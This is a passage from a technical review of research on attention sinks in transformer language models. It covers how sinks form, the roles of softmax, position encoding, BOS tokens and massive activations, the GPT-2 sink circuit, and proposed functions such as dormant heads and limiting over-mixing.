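In OLMo and OLMoE, sinks formed well after induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what followed. OLMo had induction heads after 23 billion training tokens, less than a tenth of the number it took for half of its heads to have a sink. A model can evidently learn useful attention patterns long before it has many sinks.

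Sinks form first in the middle layers. By 117 billion training tokens, OLMo had them in layers 3 to 5 (counting from 0), but layer 2 had none until the next checkpoint. Layers 0 and 1 never developed sinks in any of the three models. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model newly trained with the Pythia-410M architecture, where attention to the first token rose sharply in the middle and late layers.

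### Testing the softmax explanation

Miller and Xiao and colleagues had blamed the rule that softmax weights must sum to 1. Gu and colleagues tested this by replacing the softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 without reference to the other scores:

w(j) = sigmoid(s(j))

When every score is very low, every weight is close to zero and the head adds almost nothing, as with Miller's modified softmax. Gu and colleagues also trained a version that divides the sigmoid weights by their sum, which restores the constraint that they add up to one.

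| Attention weights | Must sum to 1? | Sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Yes | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | No | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid divided by its sum | Yes | 30.24% | 3.74 |

The third row makes this convincing. The sigmoid alone might have removed the sink for some unrelated reason, but the sink returns when the weights have to sum to 1 again. For the unnormalised sigmoid, Gu and colleagues divided the weights by their total only when measuring the sink, to keep the 0.3 threshold roughly comparable.

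The result also holds at 1 billion parameters, where unnormalised sigmoid attention cut the sink rate from 45.11% to 2.46%. The loss was slightly worse, at 3.10 against 3.07, or about 3% higher perplexity. When Gu and colleagues fine-tuned both models on about 200,000 conversations, the sigmoid model trained as stably as the other.

But the constraint can't be the whole explanation. When the softmax weights summed to 2 instead of 1, the sink rate rose to 29.10%, and when they summed to 0.1, it fell to 3.59%. Yet a head whose weights sum to 0.1 can compute everything an ordinary head can by using value vectors ten times as long. Gu and colleagues show that changing the sum is equivalent to changing the starting weights and optimiser settings. So whether a sink forms depends partly on the path training takes, as the learning-rate results also suggest.

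The explanation also assumes that heads often need to do nothing. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) tested this with artificial tasks in which the head should add little or nothing to flagged tokens. Sinks became stronger as more tokens were flagged and as the required update got smaller, and they appeared even when the correct update was small but not zero. This supports the idea that a need to suppress output leads to sinks, at least in tasks built to create that need.

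### First-token concentration without a softmax

Mamba is a sequence model without softmax attention. It carries a running summary from token to token instead of attending to every earlier token. If softmax were the only possible cause of sinks, nothing like a sink should form in Mamba.

*First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in Falcon-Mamba-7B. A Mamba layer's output can be rewritten as a weighted sum of the current and earlier tokens, with separate weights in each of 4,096 channels. These weights can be negative and needn't sum to 1. They also include a factor that shrinks with distance, which by itself would give the first token the least weight. Even so, the first token's share grew with depth. Layer 1 spread its weights fairly evenly, but by layer 60 nearly all tokens concentrated their weight on the first one. The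 paper's sink score adapts the sink rate and is computed on 200 randomly chosen channels per layer.

They also offer a theory that treats depth as continuous time. Under strong simplifications, such as the same decay and step size in every channel, they prove that later tokens' vectors almost always converge to the direction of the first token's vector or to the opposite direction.

The Mamba result doesn't overturn the sigmoid result. In the Mamba theory, the first token pulls the others towards itself and so has a large effect on their content, whereas a transformer's sink typically has a short value vector and contributes little. The two phenomena look alike on a map of weights but may have different causes. The Mamba result does rule out the general claim that a sequence model needs a softmax to concentrate on its first token.

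Jamba, a hybrid model, is less puzzling. Only 4 of its 32 layers use attention, and most of the rest are Mamba layers. Gu and colleagues measured sink rates of about 88% in the attention layers of two versions of the model.

### Position encoding and the repeated token

The softmax argument explains why a head might want a sink, but it doesn't explain why the first token becomes one. An obvious suspect is the method by which the model represents word order. Gu and colleagues trained models with six methods:

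| Position encoding | Sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.35% | 3.81 |
| Fixed vector added for each position | 32.73% | 3.74 |
| Learned vector added for each position | 33.13% | 3.79 |
| Relative distances, as in Google's T5 | 35.53% | 5.45 |
| ALiBi | 20.78% | 3.71 |
| RoPE | 18.18% | 3.73 |

The T5 version trained badly, so its figure is weak evidence. All six models have sinks, including the one with no position encoding. The first token is still distinguishable in that model because the causal mask allows that token to attend only to itself.

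Like LLaMA3-8B, the other three finished models that Gu and colleagues tested kept most of their sinks when the input was random tokens, with sink rates of 70% to 90%. When the input was one token repeated 64 times, the rate fell to zero in Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B but was still 62.28% in GPT2-XL.

The zeros follow from how RoPE works, which all three models use. RoPE changes only queries and keys, so 64 copies of a token enter the first layer as identical vectors and have identical values. Each head outputs a weighted average of these values, which is the same vector whatever the weights. Every copy therefore leaves the first layer as the same vector, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer.

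The first copy still turns into what a first token normally turns into, since it never saw any other token anyway. But now all the other copies are identical to it. Each is as good a sink as the first, and they share the attention. Without position encoding, each of t copies gets exactly 1/t. With RoPE, scores can still vary with distance, and Gu and colleagues prove an upper limit on any copy's weight:

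w ≤ exp(2ξ) / (exp(2ξ) + t − 1)

Here ξ is the largest size a score can have. The limit approaches zero as the text gets longer, so no copy can remain a sink. For short texts, the limit may be too high to rule out a sink. With 64 copies, it is about 10% if ξ is 1 but over 99% if ξ is 5, so the measured zeros are better evidence at that length.

GPT2-XL still forms a sink on repeated input because it adds a learned position vector to each token's vector, so the copies already differ when they enter the first layer. When Gu and colleagues swapped the vectors for positions 1 and 5, the fifth copy became the sink, with a sink rate of 57.63%, and the first copy's rate fell to 1.44%. On repeated input, GPT2-XL's sink therefore depends almost entirely on the vector for position 1.

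Fu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Needs to Focus*, repeated the test on other models. Bloom, which uses ALiBi, lost its sink as Llama-2 did. OpenAI's gpt-oss kept its sink even though it uses RoPE. The reason, according to Fu and colleagues, is that gpt-oss has a sink logit, a trainable number that each head adds to the softmax denominator, and this creates small differences between identical tokens. A short calculation bears them out. If every copy has score s and the extra term is exp(b), the copy in place t outputs the common value multiplied by

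t·exp(s) / (t·exp(s) + exp(b))

With s and b both zero, that equals 1/2 for the first copy and 64/65 for the last. The copies now differ after the first layer, so the model can again identify the first one.

Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested RoPE's role in five trained models by rotating the first token's key as if it stood at a random later position. The sink rate barely changed in four models (from 93.1% to 92.7% in Llama-2-7B) and rose in Mistral. They altered only the key, so the test can't exclude every effect of RoPE, but together with the result from the small model without position encoding, it makes RoPE an unlikely cause of sinks.

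They propose that the important property of the first token is that its attention output consists of its own value alone, while every later token's output is a mixture of values. To test this, they forced the token at position 16 to attend only to itself. In Llama-2-7B, this raised the sink rate at that position from 0.7% to 84.0%. The rate reached 47% to 74% in three other models but only 15% in Mistral. Doing this only in layers 1 to 3 produced at least 90% of the effect.

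The repeated-token test fits this idea, since copies of one token have nothing different to mix. When Kiya and colleagues put one different token in the first three positions, Llama-2-7B's sink rate at position 1 rose from zero to between 68% and 80%. The tokens after the different token now received mixtures, so they no longer resembled a first token. The effect was weaker in Mistral and almost absent in Pythia-1B, so the explanation doesn't fit every model equally well.

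### Moving the sink

If the first token becomes the sink because of its place in the training texts, changing those texts should be able to move the sink. Gu and colleagues replaced the token at a given position with one chosen at random for each training sample in some runs, and with the same token in every sample in others.

| Change to the training samples | Rate at position 1 | Rate at position 2 | Rate at position 3 |
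|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.18% | – | – |
| Random token at position 1 | 27.03% | – | – |
| Random token at position 2 | 20.99% | – | – |
| Random tokens at positions 1 and 2 | 1.98% | 14.08% | – |
| Same token always at position 1 | 74.11% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Same token always at position 2 | 0.00% | 69.03% | 0.00% |
| Same token always at position 3 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 69.64% |

A random first token makes a slightly better sink than a real one, perhaps because the model loses no useful information by ignoring it. When the first two tokens are random, the sink shifts to the second. Gu and colleagues don't explain why, but the result shows that the sink doesn't have to form at the first position.

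The constant token has a much larger effect. It takes over the sink completely and roughly quadruples the number of heads that have one. Heads can easily detect a token that is the same in every sample, so the sink probably depends on the token's identity as well as its position.

A constant token takes over as the sink only when it is near the start of the sequence. Fu, Song and colleagues placed a fixed mask token at various positions during pre-training. At position 2, it took attention away from the first token, which agrees with the small-model results. When it was at about position 16 or later, the first token was the sink again. This is probably because of the causal mask. The first 15 tokens can't attend to a token at position 16, so they need another sink, and once the model has learned to use the first token for them, it can use it for later tokens too.

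Two other experiments by Gu and colleagues changed which tokens each token could attend to. In one, the first five tokens formed a prefix that the model didn't have to predict. A single sink still formed, but it could be any of the five. In the other, each token could attend only to a limited window of recent tokens. The sink formed on the first token of the whole text. Tokens whose window didn't reach it usually had no sink, and the oldest token in their window didn't become one. That token already contained information from earlier tokens, so it wasn't a first token in Kiya and colleagues' sense. With small windows, no sink formed.

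The window result agrees with *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026), which names the lengths of the training texts as one of two main causes of sinks. The other is the number of dimensions in each head, which is harder to reconcile with the results from the small models. Gu and colleagues kept the total width at 768, so going from eight heads to one enlarged each head from 96 dimensions to 768. The sink rates at the two extremes were 18.18% and 19.50%, with lower values in between. But because the number of heads and their size changed together, one effect may have hidden the other.

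### How much the token itself matters

People often describe a sink as a token that attracts attention regardless of its meaning, and this holds up well for ordinary meaning. Gu and colleagues found almost no difference in sink rate across 17 kinds of text, including computer code, court opinions and emails. Training a model to follow instructions also changed the rate little, except in Mistral-7B, where it fell from 97.49% to 88.34%.

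It doesn't follow that any token will do equally well. Kiya and colleagues took three models that normally begin with a BOS token and swapped it with the token at position 16. In a separate test they left the BOS token out. The sink rates were:

| Model | BOS in place: position 1 | BOS moved: position 1 | BOS moved: position 16 | No BOS: position 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93% | 92% | 76% | 93% |
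| Llama-3.2-3B | 99% | 89% | 43% | 92% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 98% | 17% | 64% | 3% |

A head can give more than 0.3 of its attention to each of two positions, so the rates in a row can total more than 100%. In the two Llama models, sinks form at the first position, whatever token is there, and at the BOS token, wherever it appears. In Mistral, they form mainly at the BOS token, and without it the first position is hardly a sink.

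The BOS token still holds a sink when moved to position 16, but the mask token fixed there did not. Kiya and colleagues moved BOS only after the Llama and Mistral models had learned to use it at the start of a text, whereas the mask token was at position 16 throughout training.

Sinks therefore form "regardless of meaning" in the sense that they don't depend on what a word means, but they can depend on which token is present. Mistral, for example, treats the BOS token differently from any word put in its place, even though BOS has no ordinary meaning. Models vary in how much they rely on such a token and how much on the first position itself, and the small-model experiments show that the training texts can shift this balance.

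## How a model recognises its first token

A trained Llama-type model recognises its first token in several steps. The first token attends only to itself, which gives its vector an unusual direction. An early layer amplifies that direction, which produces a few very large values in the vector. Normalisation then makes the vector nearly the same in every text, so its key is nearly constant too. In many heads, the queries of later tokens point towards that key. GPT-2 produces a similar result through a different mechanism.

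### A vector without any mixing

Each transformer layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately. The first token attends only to itself, so, as Gu and colleagues point out, its vector at every layer depends only on the token and, in some models, on a position vector.

Sun and colleagues show that, for the first token, every attention head passes on the token's own value, so the whole attention block multiplies the token's vector by a matrix that is the same for every text. Training can therefore shape this matrix to steer the vectors of first tokens in one particular direction, which the vectors of later tokens rarely take.

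An average of unrelated vectors is also shorter than the vectors themselves. Averaging 16 unrelated vectors of length 1 gives a vector of length about 1/4, while a token that attends only to itself gets its value at full length. Both differences fit the result of a test by Kiya and colleagues, in which the token at position 16 became a sink in Llama-2-7B once it could attend only to itself.

Which token comes first matters very little. Sun and colleagues put the tokens of each model's vocabulary in first position and counted how many developed extreme values in the middle layers. In Llama-2-7B, 31,887 of 32,000 did, and across seven Llama and Qwen models the share ranged from 98.4% to 99.9%. The same tokens rarely developed such values when they appeared later in a text. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training text, whose vectors had hardly changed from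 their random starting values.

### The history of massive activations

These extreme values are called massive activations. They occur in a few channels (entries in a token's vector) and can be thousands of times larger than the values around them.

In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024), Cancedda attributed the sink to the great length of the first token's vector. The "dark signals" are parts of a vector that have little effect on which word the model predicts. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), Mingjie Sun, Xinlei Chen and colleagues also connected the sink with this length. They found that a few channels account for it and that the values in those channels barely change from one text to another. They compared these large values to bias terms, the constants that many neural networks add at each step, and found them almost exclusively on first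 tokens and on delimiters such as full stops.

*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) compares the attention sink and the length of the first token's vector layer by layer in Llama-2. The vector suddenly becomes much longer in exactly the layer where the sink appears. The paper infers that the long vector triggers the sink. The timing fits this, but it can't show whether a sink needs a long vector, because the same earlier step could produce both.

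### How one block produces the extreme values

Sun and colleagues tracked the channels with the largest values through several Llama and Qwen models. The values rise sharply in one or two early blocks, stay level through most of the network and fall near the end. The rise happens in the feed-forward block of the second layer in Llama-2-7B and of the seventh layer in Qwen3-8B. Each block adds its output to the token's vector, so a large value persists unless a later block cancels it. The blocks between the rise and the fall add only a hundredth to a thousandth as much to these channels. In the second-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B, a feed-forward block adds values of about the same size with the opposite sign, which removes the massive activations before the model makes its prediction.

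This explains why Xiao and colleagues found strong attention to the first token in every layer of Llama-2-7B except the bottom two, whose attention blocks run before the extreme values exist. Xu found no sinks in the first two layers of three other models at any stage of training, and attributes this to the architecture rather than to learning. That may be true of those two layers, but the late start in Qwen3-8B suggests that training helps determine how far above them sinks begin. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) reports that Qwen3.6 has no single layer at which a persistent sink forms.

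The feed-forward block in Llama models can produce such large values because it multiplies two projections of the same input. For tokens that develop massive activations, Sun and colleagues approximate the block's output in an affected channel as

output ≈ λ·(s·h)² = λ·d·cos²(θ)

Here h is the token's vector after normalisation, d is its number of channels, and s is a fixed direction of length 1. θ is the angle between s and h, and λ is a constant that is unusually large for these channels. Because the cosine is squared, a token with a cosine of 0.9 gets 81 times the output of a token with a cosine of 0.1. Most tokens' vectors are almost at right angles to s, so they get very little output.

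All the affected channels share nearly the same direction s, so a token that points along s activates them all at once, and the constants λ set the ratios between their values. The approximation is based on the weights of Llama-2-7B, where a single direction dominates the computation for each affected channel. Other models differ in the details.

Delimiters can become sinks in the same way. In the early layers, normalisation gives tokens such as full stops and line breaks unusually large values, and many heads then make these tokens attend mainly to themselves. Sun and colleagues argue that this puts a delimiter in nearly the same situation as a first token, even though it has earlier text to attend to. This would also explain why sinks sometimes form in the middle of a text.

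In a mixture-of-experts model, the amplification depends on a few of the feed-forward subnetworks, called experts. Su and colleagues describe work on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters and 6,144 experts. Its router, which assigns tokens to experts, gives sink tokens very high scores for a few "Super Experts", even though training includes a penalty meant to spread the load. Removing three experts badly damages the model, and removing the Super Experts makes the sinks collapse. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a match in timing, but it doesn't show whether losing the sinks or losing the massive activations causes the damage.

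### How the key becomes nearly constant

Llama models normalise each vector before it enters a block, which prevents a vector with enormous values from disrupting every later layer, as it otherwise probably would. The operation, called RMSNorm, divides the vector by its length and multiplies it by √d, so every vector comes out with length √d. The model then multiplies each channel by a trained scale.

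Suppose one channel of a 4,096-channel vector holds 1,000, another holds 500 and the rest hold 1. The vector's length is about 1,120, so normalisation multiplies every value by 64/1,120, or about 0.057. The two large values become 57 and 29, and the others shrink to 0.057, whereas they would have stayed at 1 if every channel had held 1. Normalisation therefore makes the large values moderate and almost erases the information in the other 4,094 channels.

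The large channels keep nearly the same ratio to each other in every text, so what remains is close to a constant vector. Sun and colleagues checked this in Llama-2-7B by comparing the vectors of different tokens that develop massive activations. The vectors pointed in various directions before the amplifying block, but the cosine between them was close to 1 after it. So even when two texts start with different words, their first tokens can enter the higher layers as practically the same vector.

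A constant vector gives a constant key in each head, but the key must also match the queries. Gu and colleagues measured this in LLaMA3-8B. From the output of the second layer on, the first token's vector was far longer than the average of the other tokens. Its keys and values, however, were much shorter than theirs. What set the first token apart was the angle between its key and the queries of later tokens. The score between a query q and a key k, before division by a constant, is

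q·k = |q|·|k|·cos(q, k)

For the first token, the product of the lengths was comparatively small but the cosine was very large.

A short key can still draw most of the attention if it aligns closely with the query. In an invented example, the query has length 20 in a head with 128 dimensions, where scores are divided by about 11.3. A first key of length 6 with a cosine of 0.8 to the query scores 8.5, while an ordinary key of length 20 with a cosine of 0.05 scores 1.8. After the softmax, the first token gets over 800 times the weight of an ordinary one, or about 93% of the attention in a text of 64 tokens.

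The first token's value vector is shorter than the others. RMSNorm can't cause this by itself because it gives all vectors the same length, so the trained scales and the value matrix must give little weight to the channels with massive activations. Keys and values come from different matrices, so a head can learn to turn the same constant vector into a key that attracts queries and a value that contributes almost nothing. In the equation for the head's output, a can therefore be large while v is small.

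Not every head uses the first token's key this way. Sun and colleagues found that the first token's keys occupy only one or two dimensions of a head's space. Other tokens' queries lie closer to these keys than to ordinary keys only in heads with a sink. In the other heads, attention depends on the text. The figure showing this compares one head of each kind in a two-dimensional projection, which can distort distances, so it is weaker evidence than the cosines in LLaMA3-8B.

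### The circuit in GPT-2

The most detailed tests of a complete circuit come from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) studies the smallest version, which has 124 million parameters and 12 layers. Unlike Llama models, GPT-2 has learned position vectors, and each head adds a fixed vector, the query bias b, to every query.

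Multiplying out the score that a token i gives to a token j, and leaving out the division by a constant, gives

score = q(i)·k(j) + b·k(j) + terms that are the same for every j

where q(i) and k(j) are the query and key without their biases. The last terms cancel in the softmax. The term b·k(j) doesn't cancel, and it raises or lowers the score of token j equally for every token that attends to it. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that it was much larger for the first token than for the others in layers 4 to 11.

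They traced the large term back to the position vector. The first layer's feed-forward block turns the vector for position 1 into one with extreme values in channels 138, 378 and 447, each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. The query bias also has an unusually strong effect on the score in these channels. The resulting key has roughly the same direction as the query bias, while keys calculated the same way for other positions tend to point away from it.

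This account treats the position vector's effect as if the feed-forward block processed the vector alone, without the word at that position. This is very accurate for the first position, where the predicted change in the block's output has a cosine similarity of over 0.99 with the actual change. The median similarity drops to 0.76 when the comparison includes the first layer's attention and normalisation, so the account only approximates what the whole layer does.

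Ran-Milo and colleagues then changed the trained model one part at a time. They used 300 texts of 40 tokens each, drawn equally from film reviews, mathematics problems and computer code, and measured the average attention weight from tokens in the second half of each text to the first token.

| Change | Attention to the first token | Share of normal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 | 44.7% |
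| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 | 3.0% |
| Swap the processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 | 6.2% |
| Swap the raw position signals at the same point | 0.557 | 99.0% |
| Set the first token's own vector to zero | 0.561 | 99.7% |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 0.283 | 50.3% |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 | 17.5% |
| Disconnect the three extreme channels from the keys | 0.367 | 65.2% |
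| Disconnect three random channels from the keys | 0.563 | 100.0% |

Both swaps take place in the output of the first feed-forward block. Swapping the processed position signals nearly eliminates the sink at position 1, while swapping the raw ones has almost no effect, so the later layers must rely on the processed version. Setting the first token's own vector to zero changes nothing, so the word itself is not the cause.

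The case for the other parts is less complete. Ran-Milo and colleagues describe every component as necessary, but the sink only weakens when some of them are missing. If a token spread its attention evenly, the first token would receive about 0.03 of it. Without the query bias, the first token still receives eight times that, and without the three channels about eleven times. Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that other components must contribute. Skipping all the feed-forward blocks is also a crude test, because it disrupts nearly everything else the model does.

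### Where the GPT-2 and Llama circuits differ

In both GPT-2 and Llama-2, an early feed-forward block responds to a sign that a token is first by producing extreme values in a few channels. The keys in later layers respond to those channels. Almost any word can be in first position in either model.

GPT-2 and Llama-2 recognise the first token by different signs. GPT-2 mainly uses the position vector for position 1, which explains why Gu and colleagues could move GPT2-XL's sink on repeated tokens by swapping position vectors. Llama-2 has no position vectors, and tests by Kiya and colleagues suggest that it relies on the first token attending only to itself. GPT-2's first token also attends only to itself, but this is not enough, because giving that token the wrong position vector removes 97% of the attention it receives.

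Models also differ in what makes their queries match the first key. In GPT-2, much of the match comes from the query bias. Many other models with sinks have no such bias, so their query matrices must produce a similar effect. Ran-Milo and colleagues suggest that a feature with the same value for every token could replace the bias.

They point out that none of their three components is needed in every transformer, since sinks also occur in models without a query bias, without position encoding or without feed-forward blocks. They conclude that training builds a sink from whatever parts are available. If so, a change that disables the circuit in one model may have little effect in another, and a new model trained with that change may form a sink through a different circuit. Their experiments cover one small, already trained model, so they can't show how its circuit developed or whether larger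 GPT-type models use the same one.

### Sinks without massive activations

To test whether a sink needs massive activations, Sun and colleagues trained new models with different designs or training conditions. Their standard model was a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of web text. They measured the sink rate as Gu and colleagues did, except that any token in the first half of the text could count as the sink.

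| Change to the standard model | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Second normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| As above, with inputs normalised only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
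| Heads with 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |

The second normalisation limits how much any block can add to a token's vector, so a single feed-forward block can no longer add a value in the thousands. The largest activation drops by 86% in one version and 98% in the other, but the share of heads with a sink hardly changes.

DynamicTanh compresses each channel separately, so one huge value can't shrink the rest of the vector, and massive activations no longer produce a constant key. Yet a model with DynamicTanh has more heads with a sink than the standard model, and the sink is still the first token. Sun and colleagues say that it must use another mechanism but don't identify it. Reserving a few channels for the first token alone also allows a strong sink without extreme values, because the model can easily tell that token from the others from the outset.

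In the fifth row, the model trains only on predictions that have at least 1,024 tokens of earlier text. Far fewer heads have a sink, but the largest activation is ten times greater, so massive activations don't guarantee a strong sink either. This result is less certain than those for normalisation, because Sun and colleagues report using 64-token texts to measure sinks throughout. A model that never trained on predictions near the start of a text may behave unusually on texts that short.

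Smaller heads reduce both the sinks and the massive activations. Sun and colleagues argue that a head needs enough dimensions to separate the sink's key from the ordinary keys. But the model with 8-dimensional heads also predicts worse and has less total attention capacity, so they added heads to keep the capacity the same. With 512 of these heads, 11.0% had a sink, still far below 46.0%, so head size does seem to matter.

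The feed-forward block is replaceable too. A model built entirely from attention blocks had sinks in 73.9% of its heads, with a largest activation of 637. Without feed-forward blocks, the extreme values build up gradually over many layers instead of appearing in one step. Massive activations therefore don't require the amplifier found in Llama-2-7B, though it produces them efficiently.

Sun and colleagues propose different roles for massive activations and sinks. They regard massive activations as global, because they supply nearly the same vector to every layer between the rise and the fall. This vector can act like a set of extra trained parameters. They regard sinks as local, because each head uses its sink to adjust its own output for each token, and some heads use it to concentrate on nearby text. When they gave each head an explicit gate that computes a multiplier from the current token's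 vector, only 6.4% of heads had a sink, compared with 41.3% when the gate was fixed in advance. The computed gate also reduced the largest activation to 186, so the experiment supports the proposed role for sinks but doesn't separate them from massive activations.

They describe the frequent combination of massive activations and attention sinks as largely a by-product of how designers normalise and train models. The normalisation results are good evidence that a new transformer can learn to form sinks without massive activations, but a model that has already learned to use them may depend on them. Disconnecting three channels from the keys in GPT-2 removes a third of the attention to the first token, and removing a few experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B destroys its sinks.

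## What sinks do for the model

Nearly every large transformer with an ordinary softmax learns to form sinks, so they are probably useful for something. Researchers have proposed two main uses: a sink may let a head switch off at tokens where it has nothing to add, or it may slow the mixing of information between tokens, which could otherwise make their vectors too similar. Both can be true, because a head that is off mixes nothing. If sinks serve mainly to switch heads off, a model should need them wherever its heads are specialised, whereas if they serve mainly to slow mixing, it should need them more as it gets deeper and its texts get longer.

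### A head that is usually off

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, studied the off switch in an artificial task. Each sequence starts with a BOS token and continues with characters from a vocabulary of 64. After most characters, the next one follows fixed probabilities that depend only on the current character. The exceptions are t, e and the space, which act as triggers. The character after a trigger is a copy of the one before the trigger, so the model needs to look back only when the current character is a trigger.

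Guo and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one head on this task. At triggers, the head attended to the preceding character. At all other characters it attended to BOS, which had the shortest value vector. They then removed one component at a time. Without the feed-forward block, predictions after triggers stayed far better than chance, but predictions after other characters fell nearly to chance. Without the head, predictions after triggers became worse than chance, and predictions after other characters didn't change. So the head helps only at triggers, and turning it off elsewhere does no harm.

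Guo and colleagues call an attention head active when it adds a lot to a token's vector and dormant when it adds little. They found that one head in Llama-2-7B is active on computer code and dormant on Wikipedia text.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head with a much narrower trigger, the apostrophe, in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. The head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to BOS. In the text they examined, the apostrophe had the longest value vector and BOS the shortest. The head's output is therefore large after an apostrophe and close to zero everywhere else, so its default is a no-op.

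An invented example shows how the switch works. Suppose BOS has a score of 6 and 50 ordinary tokens each have a score of 0. BOS then gets 89% of the attention. If an apostrophe with a score of 12 comes just before the current token, the apostrophe gets 99.7% and BOS drops to about 0.2%. The score of BOS is still 6, and it works as a threshold that another token has to beat to get most of the attention.

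The apostrophe head is also unusual because it has a sink in the first layer, before any block could have produced massive activations. It probably detects BOS from the token's vector, which is the same in every text.

Guo and colleagues also explain why training makes the switch more extreme. Training raises the score of BOS when its value is small, because moving attention to BOS then removes unwanted output at non-trigger tokens. Once most attention goes to BOS, any remaining value disturbs many predictions, so training shrinks it. In a simplified version of their model, they prove that the score of BOS grows as half the natural logarithm of training time, so ten times as much training adds about 1.15 to the score.

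The full one-layer model followed this pattern. It predicted almost perfectly after 1,000 steps, but the score of BOS kept rising and its value kept shrinking long afterwards. Guo and colleagues saw the same two trends during the training of OLMo-7B, a full-sized language model.

### How tokens could become too similar

The second account starts from attention's tendency to make tokens' vectors more alike. A head adds a weighted average of values to each token, and averages of the same set of vectors resemble one another more than the vectors themselves do. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, compares this to stirring dollops of paint, which form swirls at first and end up as one colour. In a network made only of attention layers, the tokens' vectors converge exponentially with depth. Real transformers add each layer's output to the existing vector and normalise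 the result, which slows the convergence. Barbero and colleagues call the general problem over-mixing.

A softmax can't stay sharp indefinitely as a text gets longer. If every score is between −5 and 5, a head can give one token up to 99.7% of its attention in a text of 64 tokens, but at most 15% in a text of 128,000. The rest goes to other tokens, so the head's output moves towards a general average. A sink is subject to the same limit, so it can delay this effect but can't prevent it at every length.

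To measure mixing, Barbero and colleagues ask how much a small change in one token's starting vector alters a later token's final vector. The change can travel by many routes. In each layer it either stays with the token it has reached or moves to a later token through attention. They prove an upper limit on the total effect:

effect of token i on token j ≤ C^L × Σ w(1)·w(2)·…·w(L), with the sum running over all routes from i to j

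Here L is the number of layers and C limits how much any single layer can magnify a change. Each w is the attention weight for one step of the route, summed over all heads, plus a fixed amount if that step stays on the same token.

The number of routes grows quickly with depth. A change to the second token can reach the hundredth through any of the 97 tokens between them, and the two moves can happen in any two different layers. That gives about 48,000 routes with one stop in a model with 32 layers and about 764,000 in a model with 126.

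A sink weakens every route that involves attention. If every head gives the sink 0.9 of its attention, a route with one move between tokens carries a tenth of what it otherwise would, and a route with two moves carries a hundredth. The first token is also a safe sink because it can't attend to later tokens, so it can't pass on changes in them.

The limit is only a ceiling, and Barbero and colleagues derive it by treating the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token also changes which tokens attend to it. Sensitivity can also be too low. Lee uses the term over-squashing for the problem of a distant token having too little effect on a later one. A sink that keeps tokens distinct also blocks information from passing between them, so some heads must stay active to carry it.

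A sink limits mixing between tokens only if its value vector is short. If BOS had a long value vector, every token that attended to it would receive the same content, and the tokens' vectors would become more alike.

### Removing BOS from Gemma

Barbero and colleagues tested their account in Gemma 7B by changing "greatest" to "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare, which kept the number of tokens the same. They measured how much this changed the tokens' vectors in each layer, with and without BOS at the start. Without BOS, the vectors changed much more, and the attention patterns of the four heads they plotted were much smoother.

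In another test, they asked Gemma to add up lists of numbers of different lengths and measured how far the tokens' final vectors lay from their average. The vectors were more spread out with BOS than without it, and the gap grew as the lists got longer. This test measures over-mixing more directly than the Shakespeare test, though the spread also rises when the vectors themselves get longer.

Both results fit the account, but the Shakespeare test used a single pair of prompts. There is a bigger difficulty too. Taking BOS away from a model that relies on it may damage the model in many ways, and more mixing could be a symptom of that damage. Barbero and colleagues' own training runs show how serious the damage can be. They trained models of about 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens, with different rules for where BOS appears and whether tokens can attend to earlier documents in the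 same training sample:

| Training | Test input | Sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier documents visible, marker only between documents | With BOS | 65.10% | 2.69 |
| Same | Without BOS | 65.15% | 2.70 |
| Earlier documents visible, BOS always first | With BOS | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| Same | Without BOS | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| Documents separate, marker only after each | Without BOS | 28.23% | 2.67 |
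| Documents separate, BOS before each | With BOS | 83.33% | 2.67 |
| Same | Without BOS | 50.24% | 2.68 |
| Documents separate, BOS always first | With BOS | 90.56% | 2.67 |
| Same | Without BOS | 0.00% | 7.78 |

Removing BOS from a model trained with it always in first position raises the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, and perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900. The other models' loss barely changes, because another first token becomes the sink instead.

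The breakdown therefore shows that a model trained with a fixed BOS comes to depend on it. Models trained without a fixed BOS predict just as well, so the breakdown doesn't show that models need BOS in general. With separate documents, having more sinks doesn't lower the loss, which is 2.67 whether 28% or 91% of heads have one. But every model in the table has some sinks in normal use, so we can't tell from these runs how well a softmax model would predict with none.

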